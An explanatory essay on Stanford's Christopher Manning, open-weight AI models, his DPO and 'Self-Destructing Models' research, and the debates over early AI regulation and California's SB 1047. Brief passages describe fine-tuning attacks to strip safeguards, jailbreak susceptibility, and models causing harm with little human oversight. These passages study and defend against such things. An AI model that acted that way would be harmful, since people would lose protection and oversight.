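# Christopher Manning on early AI regulation and open models

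## Manning's research and why it depends on open releases

Christopher Manning is a professor of linguistics and computer science at Stanford University who helped bring neural networks into the study of human language. Some accounts attribute to him the view that early AI laws would protect the largest companies, hurt university and open-source research, and discourage developers from releasing their models. Manning has published little about regulation. But much of his research has needed models that other people chose to release, so a scientist in his position has reason to worry about laws that make release riskier.

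### Career and commercial interests

Manning founded the Stanford NLP Group, which works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. He also co-founded the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and directed the Stanford AI Laboratory from 2018 until February 2025, when the lab announced Carlos Guestrin as his successor (Stanford AI Lab, 2025). In October 2026 the government of South Australia named him to its royal commission on AI.

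On his Stanford NLP Group home page, Christopher Manning calls himself an early proponent of open-source software in his field. CoreNLP and Stanza, two free packages from his group, take raw text and mark its sentences, words and grammar. GloVe, which he co-developed, turns each word into a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in large collections of text. Anyone can download the finished GloVe numbers and build on them without repeating the training, and releasing a language model today allows the same thing on a far larger scale.

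Manning also has business interests. Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026) lists him as a general partner at AIX Ventures, a venture capital fund, and a distinguished member of the technical staff at Moonlake AI, a start-up. He discussed Moonlake's "world models" on the podcast Latent Space in April 2026. AIX Ventures' *Newsroom* reports a second fund of $202 million and lists Hugging Face, the site where many developers post and download open models, among its investments. The fund avoids companies that train large general-purpose models. In *Explaining DeepSeek and its implications with Chris Manning*, a talk for the fund, Manning said that such companies need too much capital for an early-stage investor and that AIX prefers start-ups building applications.

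Application start-ups gain when capable models are free to download, and Hugging Face needs people to keep posting them. A law that made releases rarer would probably hurt both. Manning was giving away research software from 2002, long before the fund existed, so the investments can hardly have caused his preference for openness, though they do give him a financial reason for it.

### What a developer releases

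A language model produces text by running its input through a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which it learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did.

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service, typically by sending text and receiving text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. For example, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded its full weights on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its training code and enough information about its data for others to study and rebuild the model.

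Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief that Manning co-wrote, that few developers go that far. They treat openness as a gradient. Openness also depends on the licence. In 2024 Alibaba let anyone download certain sizes of its Qwen 2.5 model, but only for research use, while the licence for its 2025 Qwen3 models allows almost any use. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to sorting AI into open and closed, a habit they trace to open-source software. Everyday usage is looser still. In Stanford University's *How disruptive is DeepSeek?* (2025), Manning calls the Chinese company DeepSeek's models open-source, though by the strict definition they are open-weight. The article's introduction criticises the company's lack of transparency about where its data came from.

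In *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) put industry's advantage in computing power at more than a thousandfold and wrote that no university in the world could build a system on par with the leading companies'. An academic who wants to study the internals of a strong model therefore has to wait for someone else to release one.

### Direct Preference Optimization

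Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, shows in detail what such a release makes possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Manning was one of the six authors, all of them at Stanford.

The established method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. Then they tune the language model by trial and error to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model. The process takes a lot of computation, because the model must keep generating new answers during training, and it is often unstable.

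DPO gets rid of the reward model by algebra. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r(x,y)$ for the reward, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty on drift. The best possible model under the RLHF objective then has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

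Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of how people choose, the probability that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Subtract one reward from the other and $Z(x)$ disappears. What is left is a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small:

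$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. The preferred answer is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser). Each fraction divides an answer's probability under the model in training by its probability under the reference model. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs in the data.

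Long answers have very small probabilities, so programmers work with their natural logarithms. In an invented example with $\beta$ at 0.1, the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −48, so it favours the worse one. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. Some steps later, the model gives the preferred answer −45 and the rejected one −53. The log-ratios are now +5 and −5, the bracket comes to 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × (−5) = 1, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, and the loss has fallen to 0.313. If the model had moved equally far in the wrong direction, the loss would have risen to 1.313.

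The update also weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently ranks it, so pairs that it already ranks correctly change it less. The weight is 0.5 at the start of the example, 0.27 after the improvement, and 0.73 after the move in the wrong direction. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model nearer to its starting point. With $\beta$ at 5, the highest value in their tests, shifts of 0.1 in each direction would produce the same loss of 0.313.

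DPO held up well against PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. When OpenAI's GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human raters who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither system had been trained to summarize, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%. The study tested models with up to about 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

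By 2025, DPO had become textbook material. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) teaches it as an alternative to RLHF when a reliable reward model is hard to train. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler implementation and more stable training.

### Which steps need the weights

The experiments used GPT-2-large, GPT-J and Pythia-2.8B, all of which anyone could download, and the summarisation work began from a fine-tuned version of GPT-J that another group had posted on Hugging Face. GPT-4 was the one closed model with a regular part in the study, and all it had to do was read texts and pick the better one. A closed service is enough for that. The method itself asks for more:

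| Step | What the researcher needs | What a closed service would have to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Generate two answers to a prompt | Text output | Ordinary access |
| Record which answer people prefer | Human raters, or a public dataset | Nothing |
| Score both answers under the reference model | The probability of a text that the researcher supplies | Probabilities for any supplied text |
| Score both under the model in training, then adjust it | The weights | A training run on the owner's machines, with the researcher's pairs and choice of $\beta$ |

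A company could provide everything in the last column without releasing its weights. Outsiders could then apply DPO, but developing it would have been difficult. Rafailov and colleagues had to write a new loss function, compare it with several alternatives and see how each one failed. A service would support that work only if it ran outsiders' training code. Outsiders also couldn't examine the altered model's internals to see what had changed. Percy Liang, Manning's colleague at Stanford, said in the university's article on DeepSeek that open weights benefit academia by allowing the study of a model's internals, along with reproducibility and privacy.

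DPO does not require a model's original training data or code, so open weights were enough for this work. Research on how a model acquired its abilities would need the data and code too.

### Self-Destructing Models

The same access also lets people fine-tune a model towards harmful answers, a problem Manning worked on before DPO. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which he co-authored, examines whether a developer could release weights that resist adaptation to a chosen harmful task and still work for everything else. It sets the economic standard that the released model should be no more useful to an attacker than starting from scratch.

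Their algorithm simulates the attack during training. In an inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current model on the harmful task for a few steps. In an outer loop, the algorithm measures how well the attacker did and adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective, while a second term in the loss preserves performance on the desired task. On yes-or-no tasks, an attacker could get the right answers from a model that is always wrong by flipping its output, so they let the simulated attacker correct for this before they score it.

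They tested the idea on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with a collection of professional biographies. The desired task was identifying a person's profession, and the task to block was identifying their gender, a stand-in for the kind of profiling a repressive government might want. Pronouns made gender too easy to guess, so the researchers replaced them all with "they" and "their". An attacker then got 50 attempts to find the best fine-tuning settings, and the researchers repeated this search six times.

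However much data the attacker used for fine-tuning, the protected model was only about as good at identifying gender as a model with random weights, and it could still identify professions. An older technique, which tries to remove the unwanted information without simulating the attack, offered no visible protection. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to protect against attackers who trained for up to 1,000.

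That is a good result on a very small problem. The developer has to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it, which is hard when the harm is a weapon nobody has built yet. The experiment covered only attackers who are short of data, leaving those with plenty for later work. It also excluded adapters and prefix tuning, two common ways of fine-tuning that train small added components. The paper predicts a back-and-forth in which attackers learn to get past some defences, and it warns developers against overconfidence.

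The paper, which Manning co-authored, also discusses regulation. Henderson and colleagues found weaknesses in every existing control. Meta had required researchers to apply for access to its Llama model, but the weights still ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. They argued that restricting access works only if all developers of comparable models do it, because an attacker can use whichever model is open. This is close to the later marginal-risk argument, under which a release should be assessed by the danger it adds to what people could already do. They attributed to others the objection that a proposal to make open-source developers liable under the European Union's AI Act would stifle innovation. They themselves wrote that unrestricted release "comes at some cost to safety". They feared that repeated misuse would push regulators towards restricting access, and they proposed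 technical defences partly to avoid that.

### Manning's own case for release

Manning's most direct public comments on open models came in February 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model had alarmed American investors. He told Stanford University that the release should not have surprised anyone who followed open models, since DeepSeek had been publishing its work for over a year. He called it "a sad state of affairs" that the best way to learn how modern language models worked was to read Chinese companies' technical reports. He also took R1 as a sign that the United States would not be able to contain the development of powerful open models.

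The complaint is about science and would hold even if American restrictions worked perfectly. The prediction about whether those restrictions can work has held up well. By December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 models from five Chinese laboratories that ranked above the best American open-weight model on a popular leaderboard. In his talk for AIX, Manning drew the commercial lesson that no company keeps a technical lead for long. That conclusion suits a fund that does not invest in the leaders, though the leaderboard gives it some support.

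He made the scientific argument at greater length in October 2025, in an opinion piece with Stanford HAI's three co-directors, John Etchemendy, James Landay and Fei-Fei Li. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) traces modern AI to openly shared algorithms, datasets and software, including CoreNLP, and calls for investment in open data and open models that stay free for research and teaching. It attributes the retreat from openness to commercial pressure, citing Google DeepMind's practice of holding back papers for six months and OpenAI's preference for blog posts and products over peer-reviewed work. It does not list regulation as a cause, so on this account universities would be short of model weights to study even without any AI laws.

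Manning does not treat open models as harmless either. The brief by Meinhardt and colleagues cites a US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more susceptible to jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than comparable American models. They favour more study in response, writing that open release lets outsiders scrutinise a model. They also see room for American and Chinese academics to test together how well the safeguards on open-weight models work.

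## The 2023 extinction warnings and the argument that early rules protect large companies

Government restrictions on AI models became a political question in the United States in May 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license and audit AI models. Senators of both parties backed such an agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Two weeks later more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. They wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that top executives from three leading AI companies signed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two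 of the field's most prominent scientists, also signed.

The statement did not propose any law. But Altman had called for licences and then signed the warning, and critics answered the two together.

### Manning's reply

The following week, Andrew Ng, a Stanford colleague of Manning's who co-founded the research group Google Brain, published the letter *Existential Risk?* (2023) in his newsletter. It lists Manning first among the "thoughtful commentators" who had pushed back. According to Ng, Manning said that the AI community has a large, quiet majority that concentrates on building useful software, does not share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd", and thinks that people can mitigate the risks.

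Ng's two-sentence summary is good evidence that Manning rejected the emphasis on extinction but accepted that there were risks to mitigate. The summary does not mention regulation, so it does not show whether Manning wanted engineers or legislators to mitigate those risks, or that he opposed early rules.

The claim about a majority is also hard to assess. Ng cites no survey for it, and 350 signatures are too few to refute it in a field of many thousands of researchers. Even if Manning was right about the majority, people who build useful software may never have studied the risks that worried the signatories.

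Four years earlier, Manning (2019), in *Riding the AI Wave*, the slides for a talk to engineers, told the audience to be afraid of what "people with power" would use AI to do. He asked whether almost all the money would go to "5–10 enormous technology giants", and whether a "singularity", when machines have general intelligence, was imminent. On the day the extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) similarly argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Anyone who holds that view has a reason to ask who would gain from a licensing system.

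### How a rule could entrench the largest companies

In late 2023, Andrew Ng argued in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that burdensome rules on AI technology would entrench the big technology companies. This would be regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they target.

His argument starts from the fixed part of compliance costs. A developer has to hire lawyers, run the required tests and file reports whether its model is large or small. Ng pointed to American workplace-safety rules, which are stricter for large employers because small ones have fewer resources for complex requirements. In an invented example, a $2 million licence adds 40% to the cost of a $5 million project and 2% to the cost of a $100 million one. Some investors would abandon the smaller project because of the licence, but not the larger one.

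Developers who release their weights also cannot watch how people use a model and cut off those who abuse it, as the owner of a closed model can. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain why in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Downloaded copies stay where they are, people can pass them on, and the developer does not normally see what anyone does with them. A legal duty to monitor use, or to shut down a dangerous model, would therefore be manageable for a closed developer but close to impossible for an open one. In a 2024 Tech Brew interview, *Stanford researcher sees finance, medicine benefiting from open-source AI*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford said that a law whose wording does not distinguish between open and closed models can still burden the open ones more, and he gave California's SB 1047 as an example.

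Developers in that position would probably stop releasing their models. Ng told the World Economic Forum (2023) that he was surprised by how much time he was spending trying to dissuade governments from passing laws that would make it impractical for many organizations to keep contributing to open-source software. If developers did stop, start-ups and universities would have to buy access from the few companies that sell closed models. In his statement to the Senate forum, Ng said that large companies that would rather not compete with open-source software had an interest in this outcome, and that licensing would "pull up the ladder" behind them.

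At a panel in February 2024, Percy Liang said that some decisions about regulation rested on speculation (Zemlin, Baker and colleagues, 2024, *Making the Most of Open Source AI*). He said that someone could probably get information relevant to a bioweapon from Meta's open-weight Llama 2, but could also find it elsewhere. He wanted to know how much risk the model added, and suggested that regulators might do better to act downstream, where somebody makes the weapon or spreads the disinformation. Liang had a commercial interest in the question, as he was listed as representing both Stanford and Together AI, a company that hosts open models. The venture capital firm a16z organised the panel.

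Manning's reply, as Ng reports it, contains none of these steps. The argument comes from his Stanford colleagues.

### Exemptions for small developers

A legislature can remove much of the fixed-cost problem by exempting small developers. Elon Musk made this point in reply to Ng in October 2023, saying the danger came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars and "not some startup in a garage". Such exemptions usually rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model. The White House had just used one in an executive order.

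Ng thought compute was the wrong measure. He compared a model to an electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so governments regulate devices and weapons and leave motors alone. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a larger motor only does the same thing with more force, whereas a larger model may be able to do things that a smaller one can't do at all. Ng proposed regulating applications instead, with stricter duties for those that reach more people. He also wanted the government to require transparency from the largest platforms and to fund agencies that estimate AI risks. His plan would spare a start-up with 100 users, as a compute threshold usually would. But it works best against companies that offer a product to the public, and would do little about someone who downloads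 a model and misuses it at home, except through the criminal law after the harm.

Exemptions do not solve the problem of release, as Llama 2 shows. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training it took about $6 million of computing at early-2024 prices, which makes it a small project by the measure above. But its developer, Meta, could easily afford a $2 million licence and would worry more about a duty to control copies it no longer holds. If that duty led Meta to keep its next model closed, a university laboratory would not get the weights, even though the law exempted the laboratory.

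The European Union dealt with this more directly. According to Bommasani, its AI Act largely exempts open models from the transparency duties that apply to closed ones, but significant obligations apply to both kinds if a model poses "systemic risk". A law can therefore restrict the most dangerous models without discouraging every release. It still discourages the release of the strongest models, which are often the ones researchers most want to study.

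Even without regulation, the best models would have few suppliers. Kapoor and colleagues note that the cost of training already keeps out developers with little money. They think open models can increase competition among the companies that build on them, but probably not among the suppliers of chips and computing power. A licence fee would add to this concentration, but only slightly for the most expensive models.

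### Did the companies want strict rules?

In SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), Ng accuses large companies of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open-source AI. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat.

The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark, believed that most of the signatories were sincere but that industry insiders still stood to gain from the attention to extinction. His reason was nearly the opposite of Ng's. Ng feared licences that only very large companies could afford, while Calo expected white papers, workshops and donations to computer science laboratories, which would cost the companies far less than dealing with biased systems, surveillance and lost jobs. These arguments are hard to combine, since the same campaign could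 hardly have been a way to get both strict and weak rules.

The companies' later conduct fits Calo's account better. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* describes large technology companies and investors preparing to oppose practical controls of any kind. Calo pointed out that Altman had already warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome. Fortune (2025) reports that when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". This counts against the idea that the largest companies were scheming for tough laws. It does not affect the economic argument, because an expensive licence favours whoever can pay for it, whatever the motives of those who proposed it.

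### Nobody can recall released weights

Kapoor and colleagues, who on the whole favour openness, state plainly that the release of weights is irreversible. This makes regulation hard on open developers, but it is also the main reason for caution about what they release. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its owner can still restrict it or switch it off. Waiting for evidence of harm before regulating is therefore much safer for closed models than for open ones.

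How much this matters depends on how likely the harm is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a release would bring $10 million of benefits a year but has a 1 in 20 chance of causing $400 million of harm, and that another year of testing would reveal the danger in time. Waiting costs $10 million and avoids an expected loss of $20 million, so the developer should wait. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is only $4 million and the developer should release now. The owner of a closed model with the same odds has less reason to wait, since it can launch the model and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. That advantage is smaller in practice, because users get around the safeguards on closed models too.

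Ng tried to estimate the odds that AI would cause human extinction. He gave less than a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system would go rogue within a century and pick a goal that involved wiping out humanity. He gave less than a 1% chance that other leading systems would fail to stop it, and less than a 1% chance that it would gain the means to kill everyone. Multiplying these limits gives 1 in 10 million.

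The multiplication works only if each figure is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. If one system goes rogue because of a flaw in how companies train such systems, rival systems may well have the same flaw, and the chance that they fail to stop it is far above 1%. With 1%, 50% and 10%, which are no less defensible than Ng's figures, the answer is 1 in 2,000, or 5,000 times his result. Ng called his calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. It is a reasonable way to find out where people disagree, but it can't support his conclusion that the risk is "vanishingly small".

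### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues offered a more careful procedure for a narrower set of dangers, the deliberate misuse of open models. The group of 25 included Bommasani, Liang, Lazar, Narayanan and Peter Henderson, who had led the work on self-destructing models with Manning. Manning was not part of the group. Several members worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face.

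They measure a released model's marginal risk against a baseline such as a closed model or a web search. Bommasani, Kapoor and others had recommended this approach in an earlier policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. The new paper divided the analysis into six steps and worked through two cases:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
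|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images of women |
| Existing defences | Layered security; rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms take down known images |
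| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Non-experts can make images of specific people, and real victims exist |
| Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since many image models run on a phone or laptop |
| Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

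In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. The first judgement depends on their explicit assumption that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence, so it is weak evidence about later, more capable models. In the second case, they thought it was too late to stop the spread of the general image models and recommended action against the people who distribute the images and the models made specially to produce them. This is Liang's downstream approach, but they recommended it partly because a release cannot be reversed.

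They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six left at least one step incomplete. The study of biological weapons, for example, showed that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of this was already on the internet. Two other studies from the period found that language models gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over internet access in finding such information. According to the paper, an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it does not by itself show that open models have increased it.

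Ng and Liang had complained that rules were running ahead of the evidence, and the finding that nobody had shown the risk to be high is fair support for that complaint as of early 2024. It is weaker support for releasing models freely, because the risk could still be high, and when a decision is irreversible there is a good case for requiring the developer to show that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues themselves warn that their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI takes over, so their paper does not rebut the extinction statement.

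The choice of baseline creates another difficulty. If analysts compare each new model with those already available, every release can look harmless while the total danger grows. Ten releases that each make an attack 10% easier would together make it about 2.6 times as easy. The framework allows other baselines, so an analyst could compare the tenth model with the world before the first. But the first nine could not be withdrawn by then, so a regulator could stop only the tenth.

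## California's SB 1047 and the Stanford critics in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Several of Manning's Stanford colleagues spoke out against the bill in the months before the veto.

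Manning has made no known public statement on the bill. He is not among the 228 signatories of the *Open Letter*, in which academics, founders and investors asked Newsom to veto it. But only one Stanford professor, Surya Ganguli, signed the letter, so Manning's absence does not indicate his view.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

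The developer's duties concerned "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or caused at least $500 million in damage, comparable damage by a model acting with little human oversight, and other equally serious harms.

Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for these harms. Before release, it had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for others to repeat, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

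The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $150 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $15 million and $45 million. Damages could be far higher, since the harms listed in the bill start at $500 million.

The bill did not create a licence. As the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) pointed out, companies would not have needed an agency's permission to train a model. Ng's 2023 warning that licences would shut out new competitors therefore does not directly apply to it.

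The bill also contained a version of the marginal-risk test. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models. One dangerous covered model therefore could not have been used to justify releasing another, as it could if the baseline included every new model. Models below the threshold could still have shifted the baseline.

For universities, the bill's main attraction was CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers more access to computing power. The bill only provided for a group to plan the cluster, which would be housed within the University of California if possible, and even the planning depended on funding from the legislature.

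### What the amendments changed

Wiener accepted many changes on the way. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out the version of June, which differs from the final one on several points that mattered to the critics:

| Subject | June 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the developer | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | Reasonable care to avoid such a risk |
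| Lying to the state about safety | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability |
| Penalties based on training cost | Any violation | Violations that cause harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whatever the cost | The same, if it also costs over $10 million |
| Shutdown duty | Covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
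| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | A nine-member board and an existing agency |

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) treats the change to enforcement as the most significant amendment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked for it. Brookings thought it made the bill much less protective, because the attorney general could no longer sue over careless practices unless harm had occurred or was imminent. The enrolled text sets that condition for the large penalties but not for court orders, so the attorney general might have kept some power to act early.

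The change on perjury removed a threat that opponents had exaggerated. Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, circulated a letter signed by more than 130 founders, warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In California, perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have been perjury.

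### Li's case for academia

Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford HAI, made the fullest argument on behalf of universities. Li (2024) predicted in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in Fortune on 6 August, that SB 1047 would cripple academic AI research. She wrote that computer science students learn by studying open-weight models and that universities are already short of data and computing power.

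A calculation shows how far the bill's direct duties were from any university. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Llama 3.1 405B, the large open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

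That is 38% of the threshold, so Meta could have released this model without any duties under the bill.

If a university laboratory then fine-tuned the whole model on 100 million tokens, it would need 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations by the same rule, less than a hundred-thousandth of the fine-tuning threshold. On chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, the job would take about 170 chip-hours and cost about $340. A real project would cost more, because researchers repeat runs and waste some of the computing, but it would have to cost about 30,000 times as much to reach $10 million. The fine-tuning rule would not have applied anyway, since Llama 3.1 was not a covered model.

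Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, so the bill placed no direct burden on academia in 2024. She argued that universities would cross the threshold if the country rebalanced its AI investment towards the public sector. To do so, a university would have to spend more than $100 million on computing for a single model, and one with that budget could probably afford an auditor.

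The indirect burden is harder to dismiss. In June the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the bill's computing threshold. Llama 3.1, released a month later, used more than a third. A successor trained with three times as much computing would probably have been a covered model, and laboratories like Manning's would have wanted its weights.

### Shutdown duties and altered copies

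Li expected what she called a "kill switch" to cause the damage, because developers would be less willing to build on programs they had downloaded if they feared that someone could delete them. The Assembly committee had already tried to calm this fear in June, writing that downloaded models would not contain such a switch. But its own draft required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model", without limiting this to models they controlled. Brookings points out that this could seem to include a model whose weights were already public, so Li had some grounds for concern when she wrote. The final amendments limited the requirement to models that developers controlled, so this part of her argument no longer applied.

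She also objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable when somebody else misused a model, and that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" cannot predict every use. But the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which budding coders do not build, and it required reasonable care about a few extreme harms rather than foresight of every use. In an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, Gary Marcus told her that her description did not match his understanding of the bill.

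Li had a financial connection to one of the bill's loudest critics, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Lovely reports in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the firm had backed a billion-dollar start-up she founded. Li did not disclose the connection in her article, and neither did the members of Congress who cited her when they opposed the bill, including former Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Readers should have known about it, but it does not make her point about student access wrong.

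In Stanford Law School's September interview *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that companies releasing open-source code cannot track what others change in it or make sure that an "off switch" still works. He acknowledged that amendments had reduced the harm to open source but thought compliance would remain a significant burden, especially for start-ups.

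Lemley wrongly described the bill as covering "all AI projects"; most start-ups would have had no obligations under it. His point about tracking is stronger. The final bill's shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, as did its duty to report incidents involving altered copies. But another clause, which had no such limit, required the developer to take reasonable care before release that derivatives would not cause critical harm and that, where reasonably possible, such harm could be traced to the derivatives responsible. Meta would therefore not have had to track every copy of a Llama model covered by the bill, but it would have had to assess in advance how others might alter the model.

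### Regulating uses instead of models

Ng thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter in his newsletter, he repeated his view that laws should regulate applications, not the technology behind them. He said he would welcome a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, standard watermarks for generated content, and more investment in red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

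Ganguli gave the same advice in a comment attached to his signature on the veto letter. He wrote that open source had been the lifeblood of innovation on the internet and in operating systems and computer security. He asked Newsom to regulate use cases and added, "Don't make people scared to develop and release open source models."

These proposals were not really alternatives to SB 1047. A deepfake ban would not address the risk of biological weapons, and California was already legislating on uses of AI at the same time. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. Ng's call for red teaming overlaps with the bill, which would have required developers of covered models to test for dangerous capabilities. He and Wiener disagreed about whether developers should be legally responsible for acting on the results.

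### Would liability have stopped later releases?

Meta told Wiener in June that the bill would discourage releases like Llama, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Ben Brooks (2024) made a similar prediction on behalf of independent researchers and small businesses in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, a much smaller company best known for an image model. Wiener told critics at Y Combinator that he supported open source, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

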